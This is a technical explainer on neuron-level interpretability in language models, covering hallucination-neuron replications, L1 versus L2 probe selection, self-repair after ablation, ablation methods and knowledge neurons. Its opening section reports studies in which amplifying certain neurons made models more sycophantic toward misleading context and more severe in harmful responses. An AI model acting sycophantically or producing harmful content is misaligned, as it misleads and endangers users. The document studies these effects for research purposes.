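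*We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, an undated blog post by Nguyen, reports a replication on Gemma-3-4B that supports the main effect. The 38 neurons predicted false answers with 76.5% accuracy, and amplifying them raised compliance with misleading context by 6.3 points, while rescaling random neurons had no such effect. However, across all values of α, the model's answers changed on only 14% of the test items.

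Nguyen also found a problem with the test of harmful requests. When responses were cut off at 256 tokens, the limit Gao and colleagues used, harmful responses rose by 6.2 points as α increased. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the rise was 3.0 points and no longer significant. The short limit had cut off many responses during an opening disclaimer, before the harmful part. Amplification made the harmful responses more severe, but it also shortened the disclaimers, so more of the harm appeared within 256 tokens.

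The original study provides evidence that these neurons, as a group, influence a model's behaviour. Whether the behaviour is located in them depends on how the classifier chose them over other neurons.

### Why an L1 penalty picks between duplicates

Suppose two neurons always have the same score $x$, and the classifier gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Their combined contribution is $(w_1 + w_2)x$, so only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. If the best sum is 2, any pair of weights that adds up to 2 gives the same predictions.

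| $w_1$, $w_2$ | L1 penalty, $\lvert w_1\rvert + \lvert w_2\rvert$ | L2 penalty, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3, −1 | 4 | 10 |

Under L1, every split of a sum $c$ into two weights of the same sign costs exactly $|c|$, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer one neuron over the other. The L2 penalty equals

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)^2,$$

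which is smallest when the weights are equal. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for identical inputs in a linear model with any number of other inputs.

When neurons are exact duplicates, which one gets the weight depends on the algorithm used to solve the problem. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives an example in which two algorithms found different optimal solutions to the same L1 problem on the same data, one giving weight to three variables and the other to four. Tibshirani also shows that all optimal solutions to such a problem make the same predictions on the data used to fit them, so accuracy on those data can't show which variables matter.

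Real neurons are almost never exact duplicates. Tibshirani shows that if the inputs vary continuously, the L1 solution is unique with probability one. The data therefore determine which near-duplicate is chosen, but a tiny difference can decide it. Suppose neuron A's score is always 1% larger than B's. A weight of 1.98 on A has about the same effect as a weight of 2 on B, so the L1 penalty puts all the weight on A. It would put all the weight on B if B's score were 1% larger instead. The L2 penalty would give A a weight of about 1.00 and B about 0.99. Putting all scores on a common scale removes this difference, but chance variation in the training questions can determine which neuron is chosen in the same way.

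Zou and Hastie's *elastic net* combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so it tends to keep or drop strongly correlated inputs together. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used it to balance L1's tendency to select few neurons against L2's tendency to select more. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared several scores for choosing a sparse probe's neurons, including the size of their weights under an L1 penalty, the difference between their average activations in two classes, and mutual information. None of these scores measures a neuron's effect on the model's output.

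### Five checks on the list

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether L1 regularisation had selected the hallucination neurons arbitrarily from correlated groups. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, and proposed five checks for any claim that a behaviour is located in a few neurons.

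| Check | Measurement | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Chosen neurons that correlate above 0.7 with some neuron outside the list | More than about 30% | 19 of 22 |
| Resampling | Overlap between lists from resampled training data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| L1 against L2 | Share of the L1 list found in an equally long L2 list | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Intervention | Effect of rescaling the list, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No fixed threshold | Small effect on TriviaQA |
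| Other datasets and models | Neurons shared between separately made lists | At or near zero | 0 to 4 between datasets |

The 22 neurons come from three separate lists, with ten for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open. They still predicted false answers, though better on some datasets than others. Cavus and colleagues measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. In their main runs on Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for BioASQ and 0.63 for NQ-Open. They say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare an AUROC's distance from 0.5 with a different quantity, the original study's gain in accuracy over random neurons.

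The two studies also labelled questions differently. Gao and colleagues left out questions that the model declined to answer. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect and labelled a question "hallucinated" if none of the ten answers was correct, so their probes may partly detect refusals.

The correlation check gives the most direct evidence that the chosen neurons have potential substitutes. The highest correlation for each chosen neuron ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. At 0.97, one neuron's score predicts about 95% of the variance in the other's, but at 0.7 it predicts only about half. Even a perfect correlation between two neurons wouldn't show that the network can do without one of them, as the balanced copies demonstrated. Two neurons can also contribute equally at every token while writing quite different vectors. It would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner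 above 0.7, because if most do, we learn little about these 19 in particular.

For the resampling check, Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets from the original data, with repeats allowed, and made a list of neurons from each. The overlap between two lists is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. On TriviaQA the overlap was 0.47, which for two lists of ten means about six shared neurons. Random lists from 348,160 neurons would almost never share one, so the selection is far from random, but roughly four neurons in ten depend on which questions are in the sample. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) used the same kind of probe on five models and found a similar average overlap of 0.467 between runs with different random seeds.

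A stable list of predictive neurons can still be one of many that predict the behaviour. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used L1 to select coordinates of BERT's residual stream that distinguish AI-written from human text. For five of the six text generators, the overlap between lists was above 0.7, enough to pass the check. A classifier that used only the 45 to 62 most stable coordinates was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected coordinates with their averages, the accuracy of a classifier that used all 9,216 coordinates fell by at most 0.11 points for five of the generators and by about one point for the sixth. This shows that the information is also available in other coordinates. It doesn't show whether BERT uses that information, because they changed only the classifier's inputs and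 not BERT's own computation.

We would expect this disagreement between L1 and L2 if the chosen neurons belong to correlated groups. L2 divides weight among the members of a group, so each may rank low, like the ten duplicates under Shapley values. The low overlap therefore means that the ranking depends heavily on the penalty, not that the L1 neurons were poor choices.

### Prediction across subjects

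The fifth check gave a mixed result. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four shared neurons would almost never occur by chance, so some units recur. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's list for BioASQ. It is a natural candidate for a single-neuron test, which Cavus and colleagues didn't run.

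The classifiers transferred better than the lists did. The probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the BioASQ list contained none of the probe's neurons. Two lists with no neurons in common can therefore both predict false answers to biomedical questions. This supports the original claim that the signal is general, and is evidence against it having a unique location.

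Transfer was much weaker when Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes in six domains that went beyond factual questions, including law, financial sentiment, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. Some pairs transferred better, such as law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means it usually ranked correct answers as more suspect than false ones.

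Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, but the L1 penalty could also cause a probe to fail in a new domain. If neurons A and B give the same signal on trivia but only B tracks false answers in law, a probe trained on trivia may keep A and then fail on law, even though B works in both. They also use "hallucination" broadly, since mislabelling the tone of a financial sentence is a different kind of error from inventing a fact.

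### A small effect from suppression

Cavus and colleagues tested the intervention by multiplying the chosen activations by 0 or 2 and measuring the model's accuracy on 500 questions, averaged over five random seeds.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Chosen neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Chosen neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
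| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

This is thin evidence for the original causal claim, which they say it confirms. In Gemma, suppressing the nine chosen neurons reduced the number of correct answers by about 12 out of 500, and suppressing random neurons reduced it by about seven. The significance test (p < 0.001) compares suppression with the unedited model, but the claim about location depends on the difference of five answers between the chosen and random neurons, which the test doesn't cover. In MedGemma, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the random edit raised it by 1.8 points, so random edits can evidently change accuracy by as much as the effect in question.

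Suppression also made the models slightly less accurate, so it didn't make them more truthful in this test. Doubling the activations lowered accuracy too, which looks more like general disruption than control over falsehood. Still, accuracy is a poor measure of what Gao and colleagues claimed. If suppression made a model admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer, grading that counts refusals as incorrect would miss the improvement. Cavus and colleagues didn't repeat the tests of false premises or sycophancy, so their small effect doesn't contradict the larger effects reported for those tests.

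Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect on false answers either. In three models, with 200 questions per domain, setting the chosen neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate within a domain by only 0.19 points. They suggest that the neurons may influence compliance without controlling factual accuracy. They also suggest that many redundant neurons may contribute to false answers, which would explain why removing a few has so little effect.

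Nobody in these studies suppressed the chosen neurons together with their correlated neighbours, which would have tested that second explanation directly. Cavus and colleagues suggest using neighbours as a control group in future work. Their TriviaQA correlations also come from a separate run that chose ten neurons, not from the nine they suppressed. Their study shows that the selection isn't unique, but not whether the neighbours can perform the same function as the chosen neurons.

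Three edits to the same model would help to answer this: suppressing the chosen neurons, their neighbours, or both. Suppose suppressing either group alone lowers sycophancy by one point. If the groups act independently, suppressing both should lower it by about two points. A fall of ten points would suggest that each group can largely replace the other, provided that suppressing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no such effect.

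## Why can a network keep working after an important part is removed?

If a behaviour survives the removal of a neuron, other parts of the network may have kept it going in two ways. They may have carried the same signal all along, strongly enough to produce the behaviour without the neuron. Or they may contribute differently once the neuron is gone, which researchers call *self-repair*. The "either" network had no self-repair, because B's activation was 1 before and after the removal of A. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure what the other parts contribute before and after the removal.

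### Direct and total effect

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for every possible next token from the final residual stream. Because this stream is a sum, each head or neuron adds its own amount to a token's score, apart from a final rescaling. This amount is the part's *direct effect*. The *total effect* of an ablation is the change in the score when all later parts are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

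$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}.$$

In one example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In each of three small example networks, part P adds 2 to the score of the correct word, a second part also affects that score, and a rival word has a fixed score of 1.

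| Second part | Its contribution with P, then without P | Score with P, then without P | Loss of score | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0, 1.5 | 2, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Eraser | −0.7, 0 | 1.3, 0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Self-repair is neither necessary nor sufficient for a behaviour to survive the removal of a part. The copy keeps the right word ahead of its rival without self-repair. The backup keeps it ahead by taking over most of P's work when P is removed. The eraser partly cancels P and stops when P is gone. This self-repair makes the loss smaller than P's direct effect of 2, but the rival still ends up ahead.

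Conversely, a part can have a small direct effect but a large total effect. For example, a part early in the network may add almost nothing to the score itself but supply information that many later parts need.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called *name movers*, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads compensated for much of the loss.

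*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this circuit. Ablating the three name movers reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

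Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had trained GPT-2 to tolerate missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. Self-repair can therefore arise without dropout, although dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2.

Researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after. For most prompts and layers, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also disrupt later layers that use its output.

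Two kinds of response accounted for the difference. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did after the ablation of layer 18. McGrath and colleagues named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late feed-forward layers, which tend to lower the score of the most likely token in the intact model, also lowered it less after an ablation. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

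The attention response was more important after early ablations, but when the researchers ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost the whole response came from feed-forward layers that stopped cancelling the signal. At that depth, the model worked more like the eraser in the table than like the backup.

It's unclear why training would produce protection against damage that never occurs when the model is in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break parts of the network, which would favour networks that tolerate the loss.

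### Several sources of imperfect repair

Self-repair also occurs when the removed unit is smaller than a whole layer and the text is broader than prompts about facts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of general text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it rarely restored the full loss. The amount varied greatly from token to token for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that had supported the right token raised that token's score.

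One source of repair turned out to be the final rescaling. Before computing scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the other parts, removing it shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution counts for more. When nothing else responds, the change is

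$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss, although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

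Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the self-repair is 0.6, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, which is half of the self-repair. They had to cap the percentages for individual tokens between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists and not as a precise measurement.

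*Erasure neurons* were another source of repair. They lower the score of a token that an earlier head has raised, and lower it less when that head is removed. A few of them did much of the repair at any one time. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

However, the helpful neurons differed between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the much smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change a little after such an ablation, with effects that mostly cancel out. An editor therefore couldn't prevent this kind of repair by finding one erasure neuron and removing it too.

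Rushing and Nanda also propose a broader explanation, the *iterative inference* hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If the head that usually moves a name is missing, the stream still contains the signal that a name needs moving, and a later head can respond to it. In one supporting experiment, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to move names.

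The researchers also found heads that contributed less when their own output was fed back into their input, as if the output marked the task as done. But the hypothesis can't explain every case, because some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, don't seem to get repaired at all.

### Scoring parts again after a removal

A backup that does nothing until another part fails is hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same leave-one-out effect as an irrelevant unit. No score based only on those measurements could tell them apart. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, therefore measures each candidate twice:

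1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known important parts, take the damaged model as the new starting point, then ablate the candidate as well and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

The size of a change is the variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Raising every score equally therefore has size zero, and tokens the intact model was very unlikely to choose contribute very little.

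If A is the known part in the "either" network, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone, so B scores +1. In the "both" network, the effect is 1 while A is present and 0 once A is gone, so B scores −1. This score is the interaction term that Shapley values split between the two neurons, with the sign reversed. With several known parts, the second measurement captures all of the candidate's interactions with them at once, without a separate test for each combination.

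To test the method, Gong and colleagues gave it the three name movers in GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. The table shows how well different rankings identified the eight known backups, again measured by AUROC.

| Ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
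| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |

Single ablation did slightly better than guessing (0.5), and measuring the growth moved most backups close to the top. The third ranking is worse than the fourth because it also gives higher scores to heads that were important from the beginning. The top of the best list still included some heads that were not backups. Its average precision was 0.56, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.06 for a random one.

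Gong and colleagues checked that the result depended on which heads they removed first. Instead of the name movers, they removed each of 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The AUROC fell to 0.40 on average. Rescaling didn't explain the result, since holding it fixed raised the AUROC to 0.98.

They also tested whether the top eight heads were responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they fixed these heads' outputs at their values in the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The gap between the two names shrank by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows that the change in these heads' outputs helped to preserve the behaviour.

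The method worked less well outside this circuit. In tests on four kinds of head, its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. All of these tests were on attention heads, so they don't show how well the method would find backup neurons.

The user also has to know enough of the important parts already. With the ten duplicates from the earlier example, the growth would appear only after the user removed nine. Backups that respond in proportion to the damage are easier to find. The GPT-2 heads responded this way, contributing more with each name mover that Gong and colleagues removed.

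### Treating an ablation as a dose

Most of these experiments compare a network with and without a part. This comparison can't show whether other parts switch on at some threshold or respond gradually. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore changed the signal in a few neurons by controlled amounts.

Researchers asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted, like "Honus Wagner played baseball" and "Honus Wagner played tennis". They kept only the pairs that each model judged correctly, and measured the *margin*, which is the average score of the right answer words minus the average score of the wrong ones.

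Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. If an experimenter forces the activation to a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

If the neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then for the true statement $m = 5$ and $\Delta = -6$. Leaving the activation at 8 gives λ = 1, the intact state. Setting it to 5 gives λ = 0, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, where the neuron carries the false statement's signal at full strength.

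In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two *core* neurons that supported the right answer on both true and false statements. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement (λ = −1) and measured the margin summed over the two statements.

| Model | Core neurons | Intact margin | Margin at λ = −1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
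| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This is a high concentration for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In Llama, a single neuron accounts for more than half of the margin by this measure. But the margin stayed positive in all four models, so on average they still favoured the right answer even when the core neurons signalled the wrong one. The shares also come from reversing the signal, which is a stronger edit than removing it. If the margin falls in a straight line, setting the neurons to their neutral value would reduce it by only about 26% to 28%.

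To study the response of the rest of the network, Ahmad and colleagues picked out other units whose write vectors strongly raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" or "lie". Some of these units are neurons, and others are single channels or combinations of channels in a layer's output, so the paper calls them all "directions". At each dose, the researchers swapped one direction's activation for its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much margin this removed. A positive result means that the direction supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Within the range from λ = −1 to λ = 1, they describe the results with a straight line:

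$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

*Own* is the direction's contribution when the core signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution follows that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a *relay* if γ is positive and a *counterweight* if γ is negative.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that raises the score of "wrong". Averaged over true and false statements, its contribution was −1.07 in the intact model and +0.54 at λ = −1. A line through these two points has an *own* value of about −0.26 and a γ of about −0.81, so making the core neutral would reduce the neuron's opposition from 1.07 to 0.26. An experimenter who measured only the final margin would see this reduction as compensation, although the neuron would still oppose the right answer. It supports the right answer only after the core signal has partly reversed. Removing the neuron would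 therefore raise the margin in the intact model but lower it after a full reversal.

Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A nonzero slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but not that the response follows a straight line. To check for a straight line, the researchers used two doses they had left out of the fit, λ = ½ and λ = −½. The typical error at these doses was 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The paper acknowledges that this shows the response is smooth, but that other smooth curves might fit as well. Each line also needed separate *own* values for true and false statements, and without them the law failed in Mistral.

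The response levels off beyond λ = −1, so the law applies only to activations between the two natural values. The large share of counterweights may also reflect how the researchers chose the directions, since they looked only for words related to truth and falsehood.

The weights could be used to partly predict which directions would respond. The more closely a direction's reading vectors aligned with the core's write vector, the larger its γ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment predicts only the strength of the response, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicted how much each direction contributed in the intact model about equally well.

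In the models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the other directions more than the two separate changes did combined. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because when they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

### One cause or several?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. They argue that a fixed opposition to the core signal exists before any ablation and that removing the signal releases it, so the network isn't reacting to damage. This contradicts Rushing and Nanda's view that repair is noisy and unlikely to have one mechanism.

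The dose experiments are good evidence against a switch, meaning a part that stays inactive until the signal falls below some level. But the law does not distinguish backups from erasers. A backup that contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core is neutral has an *own* value of 1 and a γ of −1. An eraser that goes from −1 to 0 has an *own* value of 0 and the same γ. Both count as counterweights, though only the eraser was opposing anything in the intact model.

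In the best-known example, GPT-2's name-moving circuit, Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads and found that seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. But Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads as a group already added 0.57 to the right name before the ablation, so their rise to 1.68 can't come only from ceasing to oppose it. Their response may still be proportional to the missing signal, as the law requires.

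Rescaling is a separate cause of repair. Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in a last layer where no other head or neuron could respond to the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling. Both results can be right because the experiments differed. Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal in one or two neurons instead of deleting a head's output, so the residual stream was less likely to shrink.

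The dose account could plausibly explain some of the noise, because resampling varies the dose from one measurement to the next and a proportional response would vary with it. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied true/false answers and one GPT-2 circuit, while Rushing and Nanda saw the noise on general text. The evidence so far favours several causes, with a standing proportional response as an important one.

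### One neuron under four ablations

Ablation methods can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron if they change its activation by different amounts. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on true statements, 2 on false ones, and 6.5 on average over a reference text. Suppose also that the margin for the right answer is 1.2 + 0.8λ, which is 2 in the intact model (λ = 1).

| Ablation | Activation becomes | λ for true, false | Margin on true | Margin on false |
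|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 or 2 | 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67, 1.67 | −0.13 | 2.53 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 2 | −1, 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0, 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Zero ablation makes the model misclassify the true statement and classify the false one as false with more confidence than before, because an activation of 0 acts as an exaggerated "false" signal. With the other three methods, the model classifies both statements correctly. Two experimenters using different methods could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree about whether this neuron is necessary.

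Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) developed optimal ablation, which replaces a part's value with the least damaging constant, to separate two kinds of harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the part carried. *Spoofing* is the harm done by a replacement value that carries misleading information. Suppose a model relies on one part to choose between two labels. If that information is deleted, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the value from the opposite input, a fully confident model gives the right label a probability of 0, and the divergence is infinite.

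Spoofing is especially likely when neurons carry overlapping information. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Nearly any replacement value therefore creates a combination that never occurred in training.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's name task, ablating each of its 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers separately. The average KL divergence was 0.058 with zero ablation, 0.056 with resampling, 0.041 with mean ablation and 0.0035 with optimal ablation. For the typical component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

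The ablation method also affects how much of a network seems to matter. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reduced models to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more parts to preserve performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

Self-repair can also depend on how a part is ablated. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M in three ways and looked at the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Rescaling amplified the remaining contributions on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been supporting that token.

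Finding the optimal constant takes more work than the other methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate a model's mechanisms, starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Engineers could build the optimal constant into the weights, as with a mean ablation. If a behaviour fails even with the constant that best preserves it, that is strong evidence that the behaviour needs the neuron's varying signal. Because this constant is chosen to preserve the behaviour, it is a poor choice for an editor who wants to remove it.

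## When is one neuron enough to change a behaviour, and when does it take a group?

Some behaviours change when researchers edit a single neuron, while others persist until several are removed. The published neuron counts are hard to compare because researchers searched in different ways and defined a change in behaviour differently.

### Early claims about "an" and about facts

Participants in a 2023 hackathon looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that determines whether it writes "an" or "a". They compared two prompts about picking fruit. When the tree was an apple tree, the model gave "an" a probability of 64%, and when it was a lemon tree, "a" was more likely. They then reran the lemon prompt many times, each time giving one neuron the activation it had on the apple prompt. Changing a single neuron in layer 31 restored half of the difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Doing the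 same to every neuron in that layer at once restored no more (49%).

The neuron's write vector points strongly towards "an", so the neuron raises that word's score whenever it is active. But this experiment tested only one pair of prompts and switched the neuron on, so, as with A in the "either" network, it doesn't show that the model would stop writing "an" without the neuron. Several other neurons also have write vectors that favour "an".

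Two years earlier, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had made a broader claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They proposed that a few "knowledge neurons" express each fact. They gave BERT fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" and scored its 36,864 feed-forward neurons with Integrated Gradients. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then selected those that recurred across most rewordings of the same fact.

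This gave an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That number is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the cutoff for "most" until the average for each type of fact fell between two and five. The interventions are better evidence. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their large activations lowered the probability by 1.5%.

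The 29% is a relative fall, so a probability of 0.6 would drop to about 0.43, which can easily leave the right answer in first place. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that such edits generally have this weakness. They applied the same method to grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The method identified one BERT neuron shared by "this" and "that", and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model ranked higher.

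Niu and colleagues conclude that the idea of knowledge neurons is "at best, an oversimplification". If the method finds a neuron for plural determiners as readily as one for Dublin, it may be finding patterns of word association instead of stored facts. They object similarly to ROME, which edits a layer's weights to change a fact. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada should also make the model name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, but ROME failed tests of this kind.

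Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the answer both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel, so it would be misleading to say that the neuron stores either fact.

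### Searching without a target behaviour

All of these studies except the last began with a behaviour and looked for its neurons, so they could cover only behaviours that somebody had thought to test. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, started with the neurons instead. Using a four-step method, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together.

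1. **Score the neurons.** For each prompt, take the model's most likely next token $\hat y$ and score every neuron by
$$\Big|\, a \cdot \frac{\partial \ln p(\hat y)}{\partial a} \Big|,$$
where $a$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. A neuron with an activation of 3, at which the log probability rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, scores 0.6. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
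2. **Link neurons that occur together.** For every pair, count the prompts on which both neurons made the top five. Neurons that score highly on many prompts will coincide often by accident, so the strength of a link measures how far the count exceeds what their separate frequencies would predict.
3. **Divide the network of links into groups.** An algorithm called Leiden looks for sets of neurons with strong links to one another. The researchers ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They call these groups *communities*.
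4. **Test the groups on new prompts.** Remove each group, keep only that group, and remove nearly all the neurons in the same layers, applying the thresholds for KL divergence described earlier.

To illustrate the second step, suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, both would be in the top five on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. Shilov and colleagues require the number of shared prompts to be at least eight standard deviations above the expected number, or about 1,250 in this example.

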